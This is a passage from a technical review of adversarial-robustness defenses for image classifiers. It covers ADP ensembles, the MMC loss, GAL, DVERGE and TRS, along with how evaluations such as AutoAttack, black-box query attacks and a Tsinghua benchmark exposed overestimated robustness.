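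The evidence for the combined version comes from the same ten-step attacks. They overestimated the robust accuracy of an ADP ensemble without adversarial training by about 30 points, and the gain from adding ADP to adversarial training is 3 to 6 points. The overestimate is probably much smaller for adversarially trained ensembles, since PGD tends to work well on such networks. But if it were 3 to 6 points larger with ADP than without it, that would account for the whole gain.

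### MMC: a large gain in one place

Pang and colleagues had a specific reason to expect the MMC loss to work well with adversarial training. Suppose the trainer uses both a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x^*$. The MMC loss pulls the features of both towards the center $\mu_y$, and for any center

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z(x) - z(x^*)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|z(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2 + \|z(x^*)-\mu_y\|_2^2 .$$

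So when the MMC loss is small for both images, their features must be close. An earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, adds a separate loss term for this purpose. Pang and colleagues call the two approaches equivalent, but that is too strong because the inequality gives only an upper bound. The inequality also covers only the adversarial images that the training attack finds. If a better attack would have found a different $x^*$, the loss does not constrain that image's features.

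They trained 32-layer networks on adversarial examples from ten-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. The training attack was either targeted (toward one chosen wrong class) or untargeted (toward any wrong class). The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD.

| Training attack and loss | Clean | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
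| Targeted, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 16.0 | 31.2 |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8 | 55.0 | 70.1 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

With untargeted training, the MMC loss gained 1.1 points at 8/255. The gap was much larger in the second row, where the MMC network kept 45.1% at 16/255 and the cross-entropy network kept 16.0%. Pang and colleagues read this as better performance against attacks other than the one used in training.

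Gradient masking is a better explanation. A network trained only against the smaller limit should lose much of its accuracy when the limit doubles. The cross-entropy network lost 32 points, but the MMC network lost only 8. The untargeted attack also did no more damage to the MMC network than the targeted one, leaving 45.1% accuracy against 44.7%. The MMC network trained only on clean images showed the same warning sign. On the cross-entropy network, the untargeted attack left about half as much accuracy as the targeted one. So the untargeted attack was failing on the MMC network, probably because of its objective.

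The group's other tests give mixed evidence. The gradient-free SPSA attack at 16/255 left this MMC network with 62.7% accuracy and the matching cross-entropy network with 59.4%, a gap of 3 points compared with 29 under PGD. But SPSA with its small batch was too weak to provide much evidence, since PGD had cut the same cross-entropy network's accuracy to 16.0%. The Carlini and Wagner results support a real gain, since that attack needed an average Euclidean change of 0.85 to fool the MMC network and 0.63 to fool the cross-entropy one. With untargeted training, the averages were closer, at 0.73 and 0.68.

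### When a defense weakens the training attack

Adversarial training is limited by the strength of the attack it uses, because the network learns only from the altered images that this attack finds. If a second defense makes adversarial examples harder to find, the network trains on weaker ones, and an attacker with a better method can easily defeat it. Tramèr and colleagues made this one of their six themes after finding that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

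Their clearest measurement comes from ME-Net, a defense that randomly discards many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest before classifying it. The reconstruction has no useful derivative, so ME-Net's developers ran it normally on the forward pass and treated it as if it did nothing on the backward pass, both in their test attack and in adversarial training. Each gradient computed this way reflects only one random choice of pixels.

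Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the developers' result with 200 steps of PGD, which left 50% accuracy on the adversarially trained version and 35% on the other at 8/255. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random choices of pixels at every step, and the accuracies fell to 32% and 15%. An ordinary adversarially trained network of the same architecture, an 18-layer ResNet, keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net to adversarial training lowered accuracy by at least 8 points. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the training attack used the weaker gradient.

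The study doesn't list this theme for ADP or the MMC loss because it never attacked their adversarially trained versions, but both could plausibly have the problem. Adversarial training normally uses short attacks, and these stop far from convergence against ADP. If the attack used to train the MMC network only pushed features away from their own center, it had the same flaw as the attack used to test it.

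### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed test that anyone could run on a new defense without choosing settings. They called it AutoAttack. It runs four attacks on each image, and the image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss for 100 iterations.
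- APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn for 100 iterations each.
- FAB, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that looks only at the network's scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

APGD adjusts its own step size, the setting that had spoiled the ADP evaluation. Its first step is twice the perturbation limit, enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. It checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving it resumes from the best image found so far.

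The DLR loss deals with the problem that Tramèr and colleagues met in the MMC network, where merely dividing the scores by a constant made the attack stronger. For an image that the network classifies correctly, it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the second and third largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number changes the top and bottom equally, so it leaves the loss unchanged. Take an MMC network's most extreme case, with a score of 0 for the true class and −222 for every other. The cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero there. The DLR gradient with respect to the runner-up's score is 1/222, which is small but nowhere near the rounding threshold, and APGD uses only the sign.

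AutoAttack's other settings stay fixed across networks and datasets. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic networks and measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

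### What AutoAttack found on the MMC networks

Croce and Hein tested one MMC network without adversarial training and one with it. The table gives their percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, along with that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| | MMC alone | MMC with adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.5 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Originally reported under attack | 31.4 | 55.0 | 47.0 |
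| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.5 | 57.1 | 44.8 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.0 | 43.5 | 44.3 |
| FAB, targeted | 0.0 | 44.1 | 44.8 |
| Square Attack | 35.8 | 49.7 | 53.1 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 0.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 |

The 0.0% for the MMC loss alone independently confirms the study's figure of under 0.5%. A margin loss is also enough for the attack, a question Tramèr and colleagues had left to readers. Even the untargeted version of DLR, which is a margin between logits divided by a scaling term, left only 0.5% accuracy.

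Cross-entropy lowered accuracy on that network only from 93.5% to 89.5%, its smallest effect on any of the deterministic networks. This result helps in judging whether the group's original attacks used the MMC objectives, as their paper describes, or ordinary cross-entropy. They reported 31.4% accuracy under PGD for the 110-layer network. If their PGD had used cross-entropy, accuracy should have stayed far higher, since a stronger cross-entropy attack left it at 89.5%. So they probably did use the distances to the centers, and the attack was weak for other reasons, such as its untargeted objective. The evidence isn't conclusive, because small differences in how someone computes the scores can determine whether the gradient vanishes.

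Adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained MMC network from the claimed 55.0% to 43.5%. This is 0.6 points below the network of Mądry and colleagues, a difference of 56 images out of 10,000, which is too small to rank the two. The MMC network is also 6 points less accurate on clean images. Part of this difference may come from network size, since the 55.0% claim matches the 32-layer network with untargeted training and Mądry and colleagues used unusually wide networks.

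The fairest comparison would be with the group's own cross-entropy network from the same experiment, which kept 53.9% accuracy under PGD, but Croce and Hein don't report a result for it. On most adversarially trained networks that used cross-entropy, accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 1 to 4 points lower than under APGD on cross-entropy alone. If this network behaved similarly, it would keep around 50%, and the MMC loss would have lowered the accuracy of adversarial training by several points. This is an extrapolation, but anyone with the two networks could check it quickly.

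AutoAttack also did not test the MMC network from targeted training, which had 45.1% accuracy at 16/255. The other MMC network had 43.5% at 8/255. Raising the perturbation limit can't make a network more robust, so the 45.1% would be credible only if targeted training had produced a much better network, and the cross-entropy results suggest the opposite.

### How far to trust an automatic test

The 43.5% is still an upper bound. Tramèr and colleagues warn that no automated tool can replace an attack built for the defense. They note that AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. They don't name the two, but k-winners-take-all fits the description. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained version with 18.5% accuracy, and their own attack left 0.16%. Of AutoAttack's four component attacks, the gradient-free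 Square Attack did best on that network and FAB had no effect, which is a sign that the gradients were useless.

The adversarially trained MMC network shows a milder form of this sign, because Square Attack lowered its accuracy 7 points further than APGD on cross-entropy did. But two gradient attacks, targeted DLR and FAB, left accuracies within 0.6 points of each other, and combining all four attacks lowered accuracy barely further than targeted DLR alone. This makes a hidden weakness like that of k-winners-take-all less likely. AutoAttack can also beat hand-designed attacks, as it did on ME-Net with adversarial training, where it left 26.3% accuracy compared with 32% in the 2020 study.

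Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not a final one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) take the same position in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard measurement. They invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. Because the leaderboard uses the same test, an AutoAttack score there for the MMC network would not be independent evidence.

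The shortage of training images that motivated the MMC loss led other researchers to add unlabeled images. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation used these extra images and kept 59.5% accuracy under attack. By June 2021 the top RobustBench entry had reached 66.6%, according to *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021).

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This matters for protecting real systems, although an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it too. The objection doesn't justify the MMC claim, because the group chose the 8/255 limit and claimed robustness without a detector.

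### No matching test of ADP

The 2020 study, Pintor and colleagues' replication and Croce and Hein's main results all omit the adversarially trained ADP ensemble, so none of them checked the gain of 3 to 6 points. Such a check is technically feasible, because Pintor and colleagues had already run two versions of APGD on an ADP ensemble trained on clean images. A fair test would run AutoAttack on the averaged predictions of both adversarially trained ensembles, with and without ADP, at the original limit of 0.02.

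## Later tests of the same ideas by other groups

Croce and Hein had already independently tested fixed class centers and found that the MMC loss did not improve robustness. Other groups also continued to test random processing at prediction time and, more often, ensembles whose members disagree. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced ADP's accuracy to 0% with an attacker who could see its weights. But ADP might still stop a weaker attacker, and a different kind of diversity might work even against one who could see the weights.

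### ADP against an attacker who can't see the weights

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defenses, including ADP, against black-box attackers, who know neither the weights nor the architecture of the defended system. It included ADP because these attackers usually build adversarial examples on their own network and rely on them transferring to the defended system. If ADP makes transfer between networks harder, these attacks should fail.

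Their simpler attacker has the full training set but no access to the defense, trains a stand-in network on the original labels and attacks that. Their adaptive attacker can also submit images to the defense and see the predicted class, though not the probabilities. This attack has four steps:

1. Take some share of the training images, discard their labels and ask the defense to label them.
2. Train a small convolutional network on these answers.
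3. Add a copy of each image, shifted slightly along the small network's gradient, and ask the defense to label the copies. Repeat the training and copying for four rounds, doubling the data each time.
4. Run standard white-box attacks on the small network and submit the resulting images to the defense.

Mahmood and colleagues trained ADP with the Tsinghua group's code and settings, but used three 56-layer networks instead of the original 20-layer ones. The ensemble classified 94.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.8% for a single undefended network. The table gives the percent accuracy of both under MIM, the iterative attack with momentum, which lowered the undefended network's accuracy the most of their six attacks. The ADP figures combine the undefended accuracies with the differences that Mahmood and colleagues report.

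| Attacker | Undefended network | ADP ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| All training data, no queries | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Queries and 1% of training data | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| Queries and 25% | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Queries and 50% | 42.6 | 22.7 |
| Queries and 75% | 39.2 | 17.6 |
| Queries and all training data | 25.9 | 14.7 |

Against the attacker without queries, ADP made no difference under MIM and gained 2 to 4 points under FGSM, BIM and PGD. Against every attacker with queries, it did worse than a single undefended network. For the attacker with all the data, the gap was 16 points under BIM and 15 under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing, ADP stayed within 3 points of the undefended network under MIM.

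Mahmood and colleagues say they have no adequate explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. ADP's low confidence makes its vote easier to overturn, but that should also have hurt ADP against the attacker without queries, and it didn't. Queries lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 12.5 points and ADP's by 23.8, so the ADP ensemble's answers seem to have been more useful to the attacker. One possible reason is that the average of three networks has a more regular decision boundary, which a small stand-in network can imitate more closely. The only control is a single network, not an ordinary three-network ensemble, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ADP's loss from the effect of averaging three networks.

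The white-box attack on ADP was much stronger than these black-box ones, which agrees with the earlier evidence that ADP doesn't mask gradients.

### Random processing at prediction time

*Beware the Black-Box* also covers two defenses that, like mixup inference, process each image at random before classifying it. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) picks several transformations, such as compression, noise, zooming and color changes, and applies them in random order with random settings. Its network trains on images altered in the same way. The distribution classifier makes many randomly resized and padded copies of the image and runs the network on each. It trains a small second network to predict the class from the distribution of the resulting probabilities. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker with query access and all the training data runs MIM.

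| Defense | Clean images | Under MIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 25.9 |
| BaRT, 1 transformation | 85.7 | 39.8 |
| BaRT, 4 transformations | 75.1 | 44.3 |
| BaRT, 7 transformations | 61.1 | 42.6 |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 48.7 | 38.2 |
| Distribution classifier | 83.2 | 24.9 |

BaRT gained up to 18 points of accuracy under attack, but the version with the largest gain lost about as much on clean images. With ten transformations, accuracy under attack stayed between 38% and 47% whether the attacker had 1% or all of the training data. The transformations themselves probably caused most of the errors under attack.

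Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the distribution classifier gained nothing because it leaves the main network almost unchanged, so whatever fools an ordinary network also fools the defended one. BaRT retrains the whole network. Mixup inference is closer to the distribution classifier because it changes only the input to an already trained network, although it did disrupt ready-made perturbations.

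The black-box attacker in these tests never averages over the defense's randomness, so BaRT's gains say little about a white-box attacker who does. Averaging is effective for a simple reason. A defense that combines many random draws computes something close to a fixed function, namely its average output:

$$\bar F(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[F(x; r)\big].$$

The attacker can estimate the gradient of $\bar F$ by averaging the gradients of $m$ draws, and the noise shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. With enough computation, this amounts to attacking an ordinary deterministic classifier. Random processing can therefore add lasting robustness only if $\bar F$ is harder to fool than the original network. The tiny gain from mixup inference in the 2020 study suggests that blending barely changed how hard the network was to fool.

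Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022) similarly note in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, where they review randomized defenses, that these defenses can lower accuracy by discarding useful information and that attackers can often bypass them easily with expectation over transformation.

### GAL: pushing gradients apart

ADP measures diversity by the members' predictions on the unaltered image. An attacker cares about how those predictions change when the image does, which depends on the gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, applied this idea in the same month that the ADP paper appeared. For each training image they compute the gradient of every member's loss with respect to the pixels, then measure the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients. Their gradient alignment loss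 (GAL) combines the cosines:

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big),$$

where $J_a$ is the loss of member $a$. The formula is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine, which would be awkward to minimize directly. Training adds half of GAL to the members' average cross-entropy. The usual ReLU activation sets many entries of the gradient to zero and stalls this training, so Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced it with a variant, leaky ReLU, that always lets some gradient through.

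They tested GAL only against black-box attackers, who knew the architecture and the training data, trained a separate ordinary five-member ensemble and attacked that. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five-member ensembles of 20-layer networks, under 30 iterations of PGD with a margin loss. Ensemble adversarial training is an earlier defense that trains on adversarial examples made in advance against a separate, fixed network.

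| Training | Clean | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 53.2 | 25.4 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 | 37.8 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

GAL raised accuracy by 34.5 points at a limit of 0.03, but ensemble adversarial training raised it by 47 points and lost less accuracy on clean images. Adding GAL to ensemble adversarial training gained another 5.4 points at 0.03 and 8.5 at 0.09, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.2 points. The attacker could not query the defended model and used an ordinary ensemble as a stand-in for it. ADP also looked harmless against this kind of attacker in the test by Mahmood and colleagues.

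Misaligned gradients should help less against an attacker who can see the weights. Suppose three ensemble members have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. If the attacker moves the image along the sum of the three gradients, each member's loss initially rises at $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of the rate that an attack on that member alone would achieve. The attacker needs a change about 1.7 times as large, measured by Euclidean length, for the same initial effect on all three.

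For three members, GAL is lowest when the cosine between every pair of gradients is $-1/2$, the same symmetric arrangement that the MMC loss uses for its class centers. The three gradient directions then sum to zero, so any small step that increases one member's loss decreases at least one other's. But this protection would apply only very close to the image, because the gradients change as the attacker moves away from it.

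### DVERGE: training members on one another's weaknesses

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that ADP and GAL both measure the wrong thing. They build on earlier work on non-robust features, patterns that help a network predict the label but that people don't notice and small changes can destroy. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so the same perturbations fool them. DVERGE tries to make each ensemble member rely on different ones.

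To find what member $j$ relies on, the method takes two images, for example a cat $x$ and a truck $x_s$. It then searches within a small limit around the truck for an image that produces the cat's activations in one hidden layer $l$ of member $j$:

$$x' = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

A person still sees a truck in $x'$, but member $j$ responds as if it were a cat. DVERGE trains all the other members to label $x'$ a truck:

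$$\min_{f_i} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j \ne i} L_{f_i}(x'_j, y_s).$$

Yang and colleagues first considered maximizing the other members' loss on the label "cat", but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. They also dropped the separate loss on clean images, because $x'$ is so close to the truck image that learning to label it correctly teaches the member to classify the truck image too. Each member trains in turn on every batch, and the hidden layer is chosen at random for each pass through the data.

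DVERGE's training is close to adversarial training, except that each member learns from attacks on the other members instead of on itself. It also takes about as much computation, with ten gradient steps for each batch of images. By contrast, ADP adds only about a tenth to the training time, which is one of its main attractions.

Yang and colleagues retrained ADP and GAL with the recommended settings and measured how often attacks transferred between the members of three-member ensembles. They used 1,000 images that all members classified correctly and ran PGD with 50 steps, five random starts and a perturbation limit of 0.03. Between ADP members, 60–70% of attacks transferred. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members. In the DVERGE ensemble, 3–6% transferred.

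The ADP figure weakens a claim that the 2020 study hadn't tested. Pang and colleagues had reported that adversarial examples transferred much less between ADP members than between ordinary ones, even at the larger perturbation limit of 0.05. Their attacks were much weaker, so they probably overestimated the members' diversity, just as they overestimated robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles. Their black-box test was stricter than GAL's. They built 30 adversarial versions of each image, using three stand-in ensembles, two loss functions and several attacks. An image counted as robust only if the defense classified all 30 versions correctly. The white-box test was PGD with five restarts of 50 steps, which together were large enough to cross a pixel's allowed range five times. In both tests, DVERGE with three members did better than ADP or GAL ensembles of any size,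 and GAL came second. DVERGE improved steadily as members were added, whereas Pang and colleagues' own figures for ADP had fallen when they went from three members to five.

Even so, Yang and colleagues describe DVERGE's robustness to white-box attacks, and to transfer attacks with large perturbations, as "still quite low". This is the most direct evidence on ADP's central argument that poor transfer between members would make an ensemble hard to fool. DVERGE achieved poor transfer, but an attacker could still find a perturbation that fooled the average of the members, because each member kept its own weaknesses and one perturbation could exploit several of them at once.

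Yang and colleagues therefore added adversarial training and compared five-member ensembles. The combination had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone and did better against transfer attacks, but it did worse under white-box attacks with larger perturbations. They attribute the weaker white-box results to the networks' limited capacity, since learning fragile but diverse features leaves less room for robust ones.

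A difference in the training attacks may also explain the result. For plain adversarial training, they made adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, but for the combination with DVERGE they made them against each member separately. The combined ensemble therefore never trained on the kind of attack used in the white-box test. They say that each choice gave the best robustness for its method, so this probably isn't the full explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate DVERGE's effect.

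### TRS: gradients and smoothness together

The *TRS* ("transferability reduced smooth") ensemble defense includes a mathematical explanation of why separating gradients isn't enough. Two networks can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere while their decision boundaries lie arbitrarily close together. If two boundaries zigzag around the same line, their local slopes may never match, but any perturbation that clearly crosses the line crosses both.

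To rule this out, *TRS* (2021) adds a condition on smoothness. A network is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x_1, y) - \nabla_x \ell(x_2, y)\|_2 \le \beta \, \|x_1 - x_2\|_2 .$$

Within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of an image, the gradient can then change by at most $\beta\epsilon$. If $\beta\epsilon$ is small compared with the gradient's length, gradients that are perpendicular at the clean image stay nearly perpendicular throughout the region the attacker can reach. If it is larger, the gradient may point in any direction by the edge of that region, so its angle at the clean image is weak evidence of its angle there. GAL does not limit how much the gradient can change.

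The analysis bounds the probability of transfer from both sides. The lower bound has roughly the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - S},$$

where $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two networks' gradients over all inputs and labels, and $C$ and $k$ depend on each network separately. So if the gradients are very similar, attacks must transfer. This bound can't show that different gradients prevent transfer. An upper bound does that work, and it guarantees low transfer only for networks that are smooth as well as misaligned.

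In the experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the TRS ensemble outperformed six other ensemble methods, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE, under eight white-box attacks, and the improvement was large. Both parts of the loss contributed. That makes TRS the most promising of the successors on its own evidence, but the ensemble part may matter less than the name suggests. For any $\beta$-smooth network, an attacker who moves the image by $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by at most

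$$\epsilon \,\|\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\epsilon^2 ,$$

so reducing $\beta$ limits the attack on each network separately, whatever the other members do. A single network trained with the same smoothness term would show how much of the gain needs an ensemble at all.

The theory behind TRS concerns transfer, as ADP's argument did. It bounds how often an attack made on one network also fools another, but DVERGE had already shown that an ensemble can have very little transfer between its networks and still be weak against an attack on their average prediction. The white-box experiments are therefore the relevant evidence for TRS, and they carry the same risk as ADP's original tests because the defenders chose the attacks.

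### Later variants

Several groups kept the idea of separating gradients but measured the separation differently. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a rating of an ensemble's gradient diversity that can also be used in training, and reports that ensembles with higher ratings were harder to fool. This correlation doesn't show that diversity caused the robustness, because training for a higher rating may change other properties of the networks, such as their smoothness.

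Bogun and colleagues object that ADP compares members only on the wrong classes, so it may miss weaknesses they share in recognizing the right one. They instead compare saliency maps, which show which parts of the image the prediction depends on most. A saliency map is the derivative of the network's output for the true class with respect to each pixel. Their loss has the same form as GAL, with saliency maps in place of loss gradients. They see it as an advantage that the method doesn't depend on a particular loss function or on the wrong classes.

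With cross-entropy, though, the two can be the same thing. If the network's output for the true class is its probability $p_y$, then

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = -\frac{1}{p_y}\nabla_x p_y ,$$

so the loss gradient and the saliency map lie along the same line and point in opposite directions. The sign reverses for both members of a pair, so every cosine comes out identical and the new term equals GAL exactly. The two methods differ only if the saliency map uses the logit instead of the probability, or if training uses a different loss.

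Bogun and colleagues report less transfer between members and better accuracy than earlier ensemble defenses under white-box attacks of medium and high strength, and about equal results under black-box attacks. They got their best results by combining their method with DVERGE. They also note that the earlier evidence was uneven, since the ADP paper concentrated on white-box attacks, GAL was tested only against black-box attacks, and DVERGE was tested on a single dataset.

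*LOTOS* (2024) continues this line of work by orthogonalizing ensemble members layer by layer. Its literature review says that the method that adds smoothness outperformed the earlier ones, and that more recent work tries to strengthen existing ensemble methods with adversarial training. Testing that approach requires a comparison with an ensemble that received adversarial training alone, under an attack on the averaged prediction. DVERGE did worse in that comparison at larger perturbations.

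## The Tsinghua group's benchmark and attack competition

By the time other groups were testing successors to ADP, the Tsinghua laboratory had itself turned to evaluation. Its members had already entered a competition that Google Brain organized in 2017, in which each team's defense faced the attacks that all the teams had submitted. A defense by Yinpeng Dong, Pang, Zhu and others won first place among 107 teams, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). The competition tested defenses against many attacks, but probably none designed for the winning defense.

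In December 2019 the group posted *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which runs 15 attacks on 16 networks, including ADP. Tramèr and colleagues posted their study in February 2020, so the benchmark can't have been a response to it. Dong, Fu and colleagues, including Pang and Zhu, published the CVPR 2020 version as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, with the same figures for ADP.

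### Two robustness curves

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting two curves, whereas most defense papers of the time gave accuracy under an attack at one or two perturbation limits. One curve shows accuracy against the perturbation limit, with the attack's other settings held constant. The other shows accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or queries, at a single limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10).

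The perturbation curve doesn't need a separate experiment for every limit. For each image $i$, the benchmark looks for the smallest change $r_i$ that fools the network. Some attacks search for this directly. For attacks that need a limit in advance, such as BIM, it tries a limit, then a smaller or larger one, halving the interval each time. If $r_i = 0$ for images that the network already gets wrong, the curve is

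$$\text{Acc}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(r_i > \epsilon).$$

The halving assumes that an attack that succeeds at one limit also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of the best possible attack but not necessarily of a 20-step attack.

The paper compares ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant of it, to show how accuracy at a single perturbation size can mislead. Under BIM at 8/255, the TRADES network keeps 56.8% accuracy and the other keeps 48.3%. TRADES is still ahead at 0.05 but behind at 0.15, so testing only at 0.15 would reverse the ranking.

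The attack-strength curve helps check whether an attack has converged. If accuracy is still falling at the right-hand end, the attack stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. Dong and colleagues also use the curve to call a defense that falls to zero after 100 iterations "more resistant" than one that falls after 10, which is harder to justify because the worst-case accuracy of both is zero. The difference may matter to an attacker who has to pay for each query, but a white-box attacker can run 90 more iterations with very little extra compute. ADP appeared robust largely because it took more iterations to break.

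Other researchers had already proposed the perturbation curve in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (August 2019). Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert used it in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) to argue that measurements at single points miss properties that matter for comparing classifiers. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still argues that the curve should drive robustness evaluations, but adds that any real attack gives only an estimate of it. A weak attack therefore produces a curve that is too high everywhere.

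### ADP's place in the benchmark

The group tested ADP as an ensemble of three 110-layer networks, which had 94.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Each cell below gives the median size of the smallest change that fools the ensemble, then the percent accuracy against changes of up to 8/255. SPSA and NATTACK use only the ensemble's output scores, with up to 20,000 queries per image. NATTACK learns a Gaussian distribution around the image from which random samples are likely to be adversarial. For the last row, the group made the adversarial examples on a separate TRADES network.

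| Attack | Undefended 56-layer network | ADP ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.005 / 21.6 | 0.037 / 56.0 | 0.039 / 56.0 |
| BIM | 0.002 / 0.0 | 0.008 / 12.2 | 0.030 / 48.3 |
| MIM | 0.003 / 0.0 | 0.010 / 16.7 | 0.032 / 50.9 |
| SPSA | 0.003 / 0.0 | 0.007 / 9.7 | 0.042 / 61.1 |
| NATTACK | 0.002 / 0.0 | 0.005 / 2.4 | 0.030 / 48.6 |
| BIM, transferred | 0.049 / 70.3 | 0.048 / 71.4 | 0.055 / 70.2 |

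Under the single-step FGSM, ADP and adversarial training tie at 56.0%. Under BIM, ADP drops to 12.2%, while adversarial training drops only to 48.3%. The ADP paper had presented ADP as slightly better than adversarial training under BIM at 0.02, so by December 2019 the group's own measurements were already evidence against that comparison.

The benchmark's results didn't contradict the original accuracy figures, though. A median of 0.008 under BIM means that ADP keeps about half its accuracy at that limit and somewhat less at 0.01, which fits the 46.6% under BIM and 48.4% under PGD that the ADP paper reported at 0.01. The benchmark mostly extended the measurement to a larger limit, where ADP looked much worse. Tramèr and colleagues reached 0% at 0.01, so the benchmark's BIM curve for ADP was probably far too high from 0.01 to 8/255. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks differ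 in depth (the ADP paper's had 20 layers). The 12.2% also makes the 48% that Pintor and colleagues got from a ten-step attack at about the same limit even stranger.

The NATTACK row should have been a warning. NATTACK reduced accuracy to 2.4% without access to the weights, while BIM, with full access, reduced it only to 12.2%. Athalye and colleagues had listed this pattern as a sign that a white-box attack isn't working properly. On the undefended and adversarially trained networks, the two attacks gave accuracies within a percentage point of each other, so the gap wasn't simply due to NATTACK being stronger in general.

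BIM ran for 20 steps of 0.15 times the limit, so a pixel could travel three times the limit, which removes the reach problem of the original ADP evaluation. But PGD needed 250 steps to converge in the 2020 study. SPSA's 20,000 queries are enough for about 100 steps, and it used the margin between logits instead of cross-entropy. It did slightly more damage than BIM even though it had to estimate gradients. More steps, a better loss or both would probably have brought the white-box figure well below 12.2%.

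Dong and colleagues don't discuss this, and none of their main findings concerns ADP. They used the same attack settings for every defense and left the effect of those settings to future work. Common settings make networks easy to compare, but Tramèr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defense, which made a large difference for ADP. Dong's group also left out PGD because it is so similar to BIM, although the ADP paper had found gaps of up to 5 points between the two.

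The transferred attacks are relevant to ADP's original motivation. ADP's accuracy was within about 1 point of the single undefended network's under all four. Making the ensemble members disagree gave no visible protection against adversarial examples from an outside network, as Mahmood and colleagues also found for attackers who could not query the model.

### What the benchmark paper says about the other two defenses

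The benchmark didn't test mixup inference or the MMC loss. The December preprint cites neither, but the conference version adds both to its review of defenses. It lists the MMC loss under robust training without assessing it. It puts mixup inference among defenses that randomize the input or the model, and says that attacks that average over the random gradients can defeat such methods. The conference version came out after the 2020 study but doesn't cite it.

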